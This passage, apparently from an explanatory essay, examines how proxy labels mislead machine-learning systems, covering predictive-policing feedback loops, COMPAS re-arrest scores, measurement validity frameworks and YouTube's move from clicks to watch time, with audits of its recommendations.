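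The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to throw away some of the crimes that officers find. After finding one, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose North is getting 90 of the 100 patrols. They find 45 crimes, and the department keeps 10% of them, or 4.5. The 10 patrols in South find four, and the department keeps 90%, or 3.6. The ratio of 4.5 to 3.6 is the same as the ratio of the true rates, 50 to 40. The size of each patrol cancels out:

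$$\underbrace{0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}_{\text{North}} : \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.9}_{\text{South}} = 0.5 : 0.4$$

The department does not filter residents' reports, because they do not depend on where it sent officers. The correction filters only the software's input data, so the department does not have to alter the software itself.

Ensign and colleagues tested this correction on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, taking the estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The first of the two areas with the most recorded drug crime should have received 56.7% of the policing split between them. The uncorrected urn model, which used only officers' discoveries, moved towards sending all officers there, while the corrected one appeared to settle at the right share. The researchers also ran PredPol's algorithm through 300 simulated years. Its allocations varied wildly between runs without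 the correction, but with it they fluctuated noisily around the right value.

The correction works only if officers find crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and that their remedy might then fail. Isaac cites a study which found that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. If officers also search people more readily in one district than in the other, the correction will preserve that difference. The model also leaves out deterrence. Its crime rates stay the same however many patrols arrive, although patrols are meant to prevent crime.

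### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) provides the main field evidence on the other side. Brantingham and Mohler also co-founded PredPol. The paper uses a randomised trial run in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly assigned to come from either the algorithm or a police analyst, and officers did not know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the inputs were crimes reported to the police, not arrests.

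The racial mix of people arrested was about the same on both kinds of day (P = 0.70), and total arrests did not differ significantly. But arrests inside the boxes rose on the algorithm's days, from 33 to 61 in one division, 34 to 57 in another and 102 to 208 in the third. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasts, because the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were flat in two divisions and fell in the third, from 14.9% to 8.5%.

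The result is useful, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Arrests in the boxes made up only about 3% of all arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's, so even a large racial shift inside the boxes would barely show in the division totals. The racial mix of arrests within the boxes did not change significantly (P = 0.40), but the numbers are small. In the Southwest division, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 on the analysts' days to 158 on the algorithm's, while arrests of White people stayed at six. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may well have had biases of their own when they chose where to patrol. Brantingham and colleagues accept that the trial cannot show whether the arrests were already biased.

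The Los Angeles trial is compatible with the Oakland simulation. It used records of burglaries and car thefts, which depend much less on patrols than drug records do because victims report these crimes. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a department feeds arrests or discretionary offences into the system.

### Re-arrest as a label

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again, COMPAS had marked Black defendants high-risk (a false positive) more often than White ones. Defenders of the tool answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same re-arrest rate for Black and White defendants. Researchers then proved that a score generally cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates when the groups have different re-arrest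 rates. Many fairness researchers took up the subject because of this dispute.

Fogliato and colleagues note that much of the work that followed treated re-arrest as if it were reoffending. If the police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for re-arrest but inaccurate about reoffending, much as the health-spending score was well calibrated for cost but not for health need. Adjusting the score to equalise errors in predicting re-arrest could then make its predictions of reoffending worse. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a question of validity, which has to be settled before questions of fairness.

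Judges' decisions also affect which labels exist. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail cannot be rearrested, so developers never learn what that person would have done if released. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call this the selective labels problem and list it separately from error in the label.

Many criminologists prefer to judge risk scores by arrests for violent crime, because officers have less discretion over arrests for violent offences than for minor ones. The racial make-up of the people arrested also roughly matches that of the attackers victims describe in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. The table gives the proportion of incidents that led to an arrest.

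| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, and much more likely for robbery and assault, which is the opposite of the gap in drug enforcement. Geography explains a large part of the difference. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Police in each city arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender happened in Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They could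 not test either explanation with these data.

Suppose two people, one in Nashville and one in Memphis, each have a 30% chance of committing one simple assault that the police hear about. Their chances of arrest are about 16% in Nashville and 8% in Memphis, so a score that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate the person in Nashville as twice as dangerous. Arrest rates also vary by offence. About three-quarters of recorded rapes did not lead to an arrest, so a score trained on re-arrest will tend to underestimate the danger from sex offenders.

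Arrests for violent crime are therefore probably a better proxy than drug arrests for comparing Black and White offending overall, but they are a poor proxy for comparing people from different cities or people who commit different crimes. The evidence covers only crimes the police knew about. When Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to control for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of race changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they analyzed. They conclude that these data alone are not enough to correct a risk score.

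### Where police and courts stand

Isaac cites a 2016 survey in which more than 30 of the 50 largest American police forces had adopted predictive policing or were exploring it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. In January 2021, Oakland's council voted unanimously to ban it. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023.

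Crime forecasting continued after the company closed. It is unclear how many American departments still buy it, and in August 2025 the British government announced funding for an AI crime map of England and Wales that it wants running by 2030. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, and it lets police use software to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

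American courts have been more willing to accept risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing as long as it does not determine the sentence. The court also required a written warning about the tool's limits, including that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. Courts in many states still use such scores in decisions from bail to parole.

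## How fairness researchers came to treat every prediction target as a measurement

Fairness researchers began describing the general problem with proxy labels before the health-spending study came out. Their account started as a legal argument about hiring. Over the next decade it drew on psychology, the social sciences and the science of measurement.

### Choosing the target variable

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked whether American law could deal with employers who discriminate by accident because they rely on data. A draft was circulating by October 2014, when a blogger recommended it in a mathbabe post of the same title and summarized its conclusion as that the law could not.

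Part of their argument is that an employer who wants software to find good sales staff has to choose a target variable, which means defining "good" as something measurable. Personable applicants might be the best ones, but few firms record how personable their staff are, so the employer trains the model on sales figures. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, explain how a choice like this can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it.

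The quality the employer picks may be more common in one group than in another. The employer may have a good reason to want it, but another target might serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people. People may also record the target less accurately for some groups, as the police do with arrests. One group's outcomes may also be harder to predict. A firm with detailed records on graduates of local colleges, and almost none on other people, will make more mistakes about the others.

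A target can also do harm when it measures exactly what an institution wants. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can offer $5,000 each to four richer students who will pay the remaining $15,000. That brings in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. Better measurement would not help the poor student, because the university is predicting the wrong thing.

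The link between prediction targets and measurement was already present in slides from a July 2016 lecture, *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)*. Under the definition of the target variable, the slides list "construct validity", which psychologists use for whether a test measures what it is meant to, and "Type III error", which means giving the right answer to the wrong question.

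### Strokes and diagnoses of stroke

In 2017 the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who later worked together on the health-spending study, discussed predicting strokes from medical records. The records contain diagnoses, which depend on who seeks care and who gets tested. A mild stroke goes unrecorded if the person stays at home or a doctor sends them home without a scan.

Suppose that 20 people have a stroke in each of two neighbourhoods of the same size. In the first, 90% of them go to hospital and doctors test 90% of those who arrive, which gives about 16 diagnoses. In the second, 60% go and doctors test 70%, which gives about eight. A model trained on diagnoses will estimate the risk in the second neighbourhood at about half that in the first. It will also tend to treat signs of frequent health care use, such as a recent routine check-up, as signs of stroke.

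Tal's *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) gives a similar example about skin cancer. Developers train screening software on biopsy results, which are very reliable. But American doctors typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage of the disease, so the data may contain too few early cases among Black patients. Even if every label is correct, the software could be worse at spotting early cancer in Black patients.

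### How a team settled on a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* examines how people choose a target in practice. One author worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017 at a large American company, which the paper calls DataVector. The paper draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes.

CarCorp, a DataVector subsidiary, collected details of people with poor credit who needed car loans and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Eventually they agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer buying the lead would finance.

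CarCorp could not predict this, because few dealers told it whom they had financed. Staff turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. The law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact scores without each person's consent, and the company had approximate ranges for only about a tenth of its leads. The ranges came from several suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts pointed out that approval became much more likely above a score of 500, so the data scientist could sort everyone into two classes, above and below 500. But many people scored between 476 and 525, and his models sorted them little better than chance. Free tax data did not help, the team decided against buying better data, and two months later the project stopped.

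Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get financing, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each step was sensible given the data available. But the final definition of a good lead was the same for every dealer, although the original had varied between them. Someone with a score of 480 became a bad lead, even if one dealer would gladly have financed them.

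Passi and Barocas found that teams rarely considered ethical questions explicitly when they made such choices. The CarCorp project never produced a working model, so it cannot show what harm the choices would have done, but the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects. In the lecture *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) also saw an advantage in having to state a problem formally, since it lets people debate the problem and can bring out the values behind a project.

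### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long inferred things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or political ideology, from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argued that developers who train a model on a proxy are doing the same thing, often without realising it. In their terms, the developers *operationalise* a construct, turning an abstract idea into something they can compute. This requires assumptions about how the idea relates to the data, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms studied in fairness research to assumptions that nobody stated or tested.

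Even measuring height requires assumptions. Comparing men's and women's heights using dating profiles means assuming that both exaggerate equally, but men exaggerate more often and by more.

A measure is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result when the thing being measured has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system added up a claimant's income over one-month periods counted from the date the person applied. If someone received £1,000 on both 30 March and 29 April, the two payments could fall in the same period, and the system could treat them as an income of £2,000 a month and cut the benefit. The developers could have caught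 this by changing the start date and checking whether the calculated income changed.

A measure can be reliable and still wrong. For example, the reading-help log would probably show one visit for the bus pupil every year. *Validity* is the extent to which a measure captures what people intend it to capture. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and distinguish seven kinds. The table uses their examples, except for the last, which comes from research on predictive policing.

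| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Income, as a measure of social and economic status, puts a chief executive above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Re-arrest leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes false arrests. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other good measures of the same thing? | Sarah Wysocki, a teacher, got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
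| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Predicted health costs partly reflect access to care, and so race. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that developers did not build into it? | Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not equally ill. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit well-founded ideas about the construct? | Teacher scores that jump from 6 to 96 would fit few ideas about good teaching. |
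| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Crime forecasts direct patrols, which change the next crime records. |

Agreement between measures can be misleading if they share the same flaw. COMPAS scores, for example, would probably match those of other tools trained on arrests. But comparing measures can also support a proxy. Coston and colleagues describe the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and concluded that removal was a reasonable proxy for harm.

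Jacobs and Wallach then applied the same reasoning to fairness itself. They argue that the apparent choice between formulas in the COMPAS dispute, calibration or equal error rates, came from different ideas of what fairness is. They think people should debate those ideas openly as values, because mathematics makes the debate harder to follow for the people the systems affect.

Researchers have since applied the vocabulary of measurement to language software. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) applies it to tests for social bias, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies it to the use of one language model to judge the output of others.

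### Recorded and wanted outcomes

Guerdan and colleagues combined these ideas with causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each cause to its effect. They write $Y$ for the recorded outcome (the label) and $Y^*$ for the outcome that decision makers want to know (the construct). $X$ is the information that the model has, $Z$ is what people know but the model does not, and $D$ is the decision. Both $X$ and $Z$ influence a person's decision, which often changes both $Y$ and $Y^*$.

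Suppose the school district has already offered tuition for several years, with teachers choosing the pupils, and now trains its model on the log from those years. Guerdan and colleagues list five sources of bias, and all of them could affect the district:

- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between $Y$ and $Y^*$, such as the bus pupil's missing visits.
- *Intervention effects* arise because past decisions changed the outcomes. Say that pupils with poor grades would make eight visits a year without tuition and two with it, and that three-quarters of them received it. The log shows an average of $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 8 = 3.5$ visits. Pupils with middling grades, who never had tuition, average four. The model will rank the middling pupils as needier, and the district will take tuition away from the pupils it was helping.
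- *Selective labels* are a problem because the log shows what each pupil did with tuition or without it, but never both.
- *Selection bias* occurs when past decisions followed a pattern. If teachers offered tuition to nearly every pupil on one housing estate, the district has hardly any evidence of how children there manage without it.
- *Confounding* occurs when something missing from the data affected both the decision and the outcome. Teachers may have given tuition to pupils whose parents were separating, and those pupils might have needed more help anyway. Comparing pupils with the same grades would then make tuition look less useful than it is.

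When the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when someone estimates how much fat is in a meal, only measurement error can arise.

Guerdan and colleagues divide the developers' work into two steps. The first estimates the wanted outcome from whatever data exist, and the second trains a model to predict that estimate:

$$\hat{Y}^* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y] \qquad\qquad \hat{Y} = F_p[X]$$

$Z_r$ is information that developers have while building the model but cannot use afterwards, such as race where the law forbids its use. Developers can test the second step on held-out cases, but they cannot test the first step this way because nobody has a record of $Y^*$. Developers who train directly on the label have still taken the first step, by assuming that $Y^* = Y$.

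Developers can check a proxy indirectly by training a model on it and testing the model against several other proxies, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with costs and illnesses. They can also use the "Oracle Test", which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a study of child welfare screening. In this test, developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them.

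Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with an algorithm's help. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as the outcome of interest, gave the person no information that the algorithm lacked, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. Their framework leaves out systems that learn repeatedly from the results of their own decisions, so it does not describe the feedback loop in predictive policing.

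### When a better label is not enough

Obermeyer and colleagues thought that developers could fix label bias by choosing a better label. Tal, a philosopher who studies measurement, argues that this is often not enough. His main example is from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, to help decide which ones to admit to hospital. The network predicted deaths fairly well. A second program, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

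The likely reason was that doctors often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. A hospital that relied on the network might have sent them home. The death records were accurate, and death was the right outcome to worry about, so no better label was available. But doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care, and the records showed who died after the riskiest patients had received more care. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network was outer misaligned even though its label was correct.

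Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. The desired quantity is *counterfactual*, meaning it concerns what would happen in circumstances that did not occur. More data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because its doctors would still treat asthmatic patients differently. Tal thinks a standard fairness formula would not reveal it either.

He would like developers to imitate the people who run atomic clocks. The official definition of a second assumes an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. Physicists therefore treat no clock as exact. They vary conditions such as the density of the atoms, estimate how the clock would run in the ideal case, and report their uncertainty. Developers would likewise state what they want to hold equal, investigate how the real data differ from that, and report accuracy against the ideal case instead of the labels.

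This is harder in a hospital. Physicists have a good theory of caesium and can vary its density, but no doctor could withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients to see how many died. People may also disagree about what to hold equal. Tal notes that patients, doctors and insurers may want different things from the same prediction.

He also rejects the common view that fairness requires giving up some accuracy. Correcting the asthmatic patients' scores would make the model fairer, and also more accurate when measured against what doctors wanted to know. But this depends on including the fair comparison in the definition of the target, so people who disagree about what is fair would also disagree about what is accurate.

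Better labels are still useful if Tal is right. He treats the use of cost as a proxy for illness as a separate problem, "proxy bias", and it can be the larger one. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the care programme had too few patients to have changed many labels, though patients' other care still affected how ill they became. The counterfactual problem grows as a programme reaches more of the people it is meant for. A score that works well at first could therefore get worse if developers retrain it on data from patients the programme has already helped.

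### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Proxy labels continued to cause problems in new systems. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, used inaccurate claims as the label for detecting benefit fraud, although many were honest mistakes. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gave developers a statistical test for one of the seven kinds of validity, which they could run before deploying a system.

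The developer names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the wanted one, and an impermissible outcome that the score should not be predicting, such as race. The test converts the score into a separate probability for each outcome and measures the error with a loss function, such as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The score passes if there is strong statistical evidence that it predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the score may be tracking the wrong thing or the sample may be too small.

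Coston tried the test on American law school data. She trained models to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median, using admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall law school grades and passing the bar exam. Her basic model passed for gender but not for race, which was predicted better than any of the permissible outcomes for 91% of students. A second model, trained specifically to hide race, did not pass for race either.

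These results for race are partly a product of the data, in which 93% of the students were White. If a score contained no information about race or grades, the conversion step would give every student a 93% chance of being White, for an average log loss of about 0.25, and a 50% chance of being above the median grade, for a loss of 0.69. Random numbers would therefore seem to predict race much better than grades, and could not pass the test. Coston introduced the conversion step to keep differences in how common each outcome is from distorting the comparison, but it does not fully prevent this.

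Another of her figures, which does not depend on the proportion of White students, is better evidence against the basic model. If we pick one White student and one non-White student at random, the model gives the White student the higher score 89% of the time. If we instead pick one student whose first-year grades were above the median and one whose grades were not, it ranks them correctly only 63% of the time. The evidence against the second model is weaker, because its scores had a correlation of 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the basic model.

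Coston also tested COMPAS on the data from Broward County, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The score narrowly failed for race, with a P value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, and clearly failed for being under 25. Under-25s are a minority of the defendants, though, so the age test has the same difficulty as with the law students. COMPAS distinguished under-25s from older defendants almost as well (69% of pairs) as it distinguished defendants the police re-arrested from those they did not (70%).

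Passing the test would not have made re-arrest a good measure of crime, and the data left out defendants whom judges had kept in jail. Developers can also test only for impermissible outcomes they have thought of. If a score does not pass, Coston recommends collecting more data and then, if it still does not pass, reconsidering what to predict instead of adjusting the model until the result changes.

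## Clicks, watch time and reactions at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube and Facebook have each changed the label behind their recommendations several times, usually because their engineers saw problems with the old one. Both companies can try a new label on a sample of users and compare results within weeks, which a hospital can't easily do with a risk score. But they mostly compare clicks, time spent and comments, so the tests rely on the same kind of proxy as the labels.

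### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team used machine learning to get as many clicks as possible. Views rose quickly, but according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team then noticed that people were hopping from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it shows the match, finds someone talking about it in a bedroom, and tries another, adding a click with each disappointing video.

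In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by how much viewing time they added, and it later did the same for search results. YouTube explained why it used watch time as a proxy for viewers' happiness: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". It also said that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue. YouTube kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%.

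Some video makers had already started shortening their videos so that more people would reach the end, while others were lengthening theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither would reliably work, because it was counting the length of the whole viewing session.

### Predicting minutes

Covington, Adams and Sargin's *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes the system that Google's engineers had built by 2016. One neural network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each person, and a second ranks them.

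The engineers acknowledge that they rarely learn whether a viewer was satisfied. YouTube had thumbs-up buttons and surveys, but the first network learned from completed videos because these were far more plentiful. Covington and colleagues call this kind of substitute task a "surrogate problem". They found that the choice of surrogate mattered a great deal in live tests and was very hard to judge beforehand.

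A model can also solve the surrogate problem too well. If someone has just searched for Taylor Swift, the videos they are most likely to watch next are those on the search results page. A model that knows about the search therefore repeats those results on the homepage, where they performed very badly. The engineers fixed this by hiding some information from the model, such as the order of past searches.

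The second network predicts watch time. Its training data consist of *impressions*, the occasions on which YouTube showed someone a video. Some led to a click and most did not. The engineers used weighted logistic regression, as The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, or the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The weighted version counts each clicked impression as many times as the minutes that the person watched. If YouTube shows a video $N$ times, and $k$ people click and watch for $T_1, \dots, T_k$ minutes, the model learns

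$$\text{odds} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-p} \approx E[T]$$

where $E[T]$ is the average watch time per impression, counting unclicked impressions as zero, and $p = k/N$ is the click rate. The approximation works because most people click on only a small fraction of what they see.

Here are three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per impression | Odds the model learns |
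|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan in a bedroom, misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Real match highlights | 40 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Three-hour film about a secret world government | 20 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A system that ranks by clicks puts the fan first. Ranking by watch time moves the fan to the bottom, as intended, but it also puts the conspiracy film above the highlights, although half as many people chose it. Minutes watched don't show whether those 20 people were fascinated, fell asleep or later regretted staying up to watch.

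YouTube's engineers kept tuning the system's final formula with live tests, though Tubefilter (2017) quotes them as saying that it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

### Asking viewers

YouTube soon found fault with watch time too. In its own account, YouTube mentions people staying up late to watch random videos and says it did not want viewers to regret the time they spent. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

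The surveys ask people to rate a video from one to five stars. YouTube counts the time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave it four or five. Most people never answer, so the company trained another model to predict everyone's ratings, and it tests that model on survey answers it left out of training.

The held-back answers show whether YouTube can predict a star rating, but not whether people who fill in surveys resemble those who don't, or whether viewers who give five stars will still be glad a week later that they watched the video. YouTube also says it does not want to recommend a video claiming that the Earth is flat, even to someone who would be very satisfied with it. So human evaluators rate videos and channels, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. The system promotes "authoritative" news and demotes "borderline" videos,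 which come close to breaking YouTube's rules. The ranking therefore depends on YouTube's view of what is good for viewers, as well as on what they do and say they like.

The Mozilla Foundation doubts that much changed, arguing that the evidence suggests YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. In 2019 YouTube was working on a metric called "quality watch time", but according to Fortune it had not yet decided how the metric would work. More recently, PPC Land quoted Beaupré, a YouTube director, as saying, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

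### What Chaslot and Tufekci charged

In February 2018 the Guardian published criticisms of YouTube by Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on its recommendations before Google dismissed him in 2013. He said that watch time had been the priority and that his colleagues had treated everything else as a distraction. After leaving, he wrote a program that began with a search, followed the top recommendations from each video and recorded the results, without using any viewing history. He ran it before the 2016 US election, starting equally often from searches for Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's names. The Guardian examined 1,000 of the videos the program had recorded most often and classed 551 as favouring Trump, 92 as favouring Clinton and the rest as neutral or irrelevant. Google rejected both the method and the conclusions.

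In the New York Times that March, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued more broadly that YouTube promoted ever more extreme videos to keep people engaged. After she watched videos of Trump rallies for her research, YouTube started to offer her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched left-wing candidates on another account, it offered left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) counts her among the first to make this argument.

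Neither Chaslot nor Tufekci had evidence about what most users watched, and Tufekci was describing what she saw on her own accounts. Her argument also holds only if YouTube recommends more extreme videos, people watch them because of the recommendation, and watching them changes what people think. Researchers have since tested each of these claims.

### What the audits found

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube's news section in France during the 2022 presidential campaign. The researchers ran more than 12,000 sessions using automated browsers with no viewing history. In each session, the browser opened a random video from the news section, watched for about five minutes, and let autoplay choose the next four videos. The researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations shown alongside the videos and labelled the 1,000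 most frequent sources.

Between the first video and the fifth, recommendations of television, radio, press and online news outlets fell by 28.6%, while those of creators native to YouTube, including politicians, rose by 27.5%. Newspapers fell most, from about 24,000 recommendations to 8,000. At the first step, news outlets had about four times as many recommendations as the creators, so the data support a shift towards creators better than the abstract's claim that the system favours them over established journalism from the outset.

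Among politicians' own channels, those of the far left and far right received almost all the recommendations. Figeac and colleagues report 444,116 for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, but these figures do not fit the rest of the paper, because together they are about twice the total for all YouTube creators. The sample sizes in the regressions, which do add up to the full 1.31 million recommendations, imply about 88,000 for the far left, 15,000 for the far right and only 1,000 for the left, centre and right combined. On those figures, far-left and far-right politicians received about 8% of all recommendations and 99% of those for politicians with a party label.

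That imbalance was there at the first video and grew only slightly afterwards, so the study doesn't show viewers drifting from moderate politics to extremes. The 1,000 sources included only five channels from the moderate left and two from the centre. Moderate politicians probably reach YouTube mostly through television clips, which the researchers counted as television. Figeac and colleagues accept that their design can't separate bias in the recommendations from differences in what politicians upload.

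*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, that tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. The researchers built a site resembling YouTube, with real videos and recommendations taken from YouTube. Participants answered questions about politics, and a week later each began with a video on gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose what to watch next from four options, up to a total of five videos. The researchers randomly assigned some people to a "slanted" system, which mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one, and others to a "balanced" system, which mixed the two sides equally. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), describes the design.

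The slanted system changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but it barely changed their views on policy or their feelings about the other party. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues write that the results don't rule out that YouTube radicalises people, because they didn't test years of viewing or especially susceptible people. They also warn that academic experiments can't reliably detect very small effects.

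Evidence on real viewing habits mostly suggests that YouTube's algorithm does not lead people to radical videos. In a study published in 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users, then made some accounts follow only the recommendations. Accounts with an extremist history that switched to moderate videos soon stopped receiving extremist recommendations. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they normally do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). An earlier study by Hosseinmardi's group used web-browsing records from a large American panel between 2016 and 2019 and found that people often reached radical videos through links on other sites.

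Some audits give the critics more support:

- Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly 6 million commenters across 349 channels in 2019. People who commented on milder right-wing channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, and YouTube did recommend the second kind to viewers of the first. The researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right, and their data could not separate the algorithm's influence from the commenters' own tastes.
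- Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts to act like users of different political leanings, and argued that YouTube directed the right-wing ones towards extreme content.
- A further team asked people to log in to their own accounts and click a fixed position in the list of recommendations, such as always the first, for more than 20 videos. The recommendations leaned modestly towards each person's politics, and for everyone they leaned slightly to the right of centre.

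*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls the evidence on the current recommender mixed, with several studies finding that it moderates what people see. The strong version of Tufekci's claim, that the algorithm commonly turns ordinary viewers into extremists, has little support.

Most of this research describes the system after January 2019, when YouTube began to demote borderline videos. YouTube says this cut by 70% the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. If that figure is right, recommendations had been driving a lot of viewing of such videos, and studies of the current system reveal little about the one that Chaslot and Tufekci criticised. The browsing records from 2016 to 2019 do cover that period, but they show how people arrived at a video more clearly than why they stayed.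 Researchers quoted in Paul's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* also point out that even slight amplification could do damage across so many users.

YouTube denies that extreme videos were good for business. It says that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, that many advertisers avoid them, and that independent research does not show recommendations steering people towards extremes. It also says that demoting tabloid-style videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. This small gain suggests that ranking each video by expected minutes did not maximize watch time in the long run, perhaps because viewers clicked on the tabloid videos and then came back less often.

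### Points for a reaction

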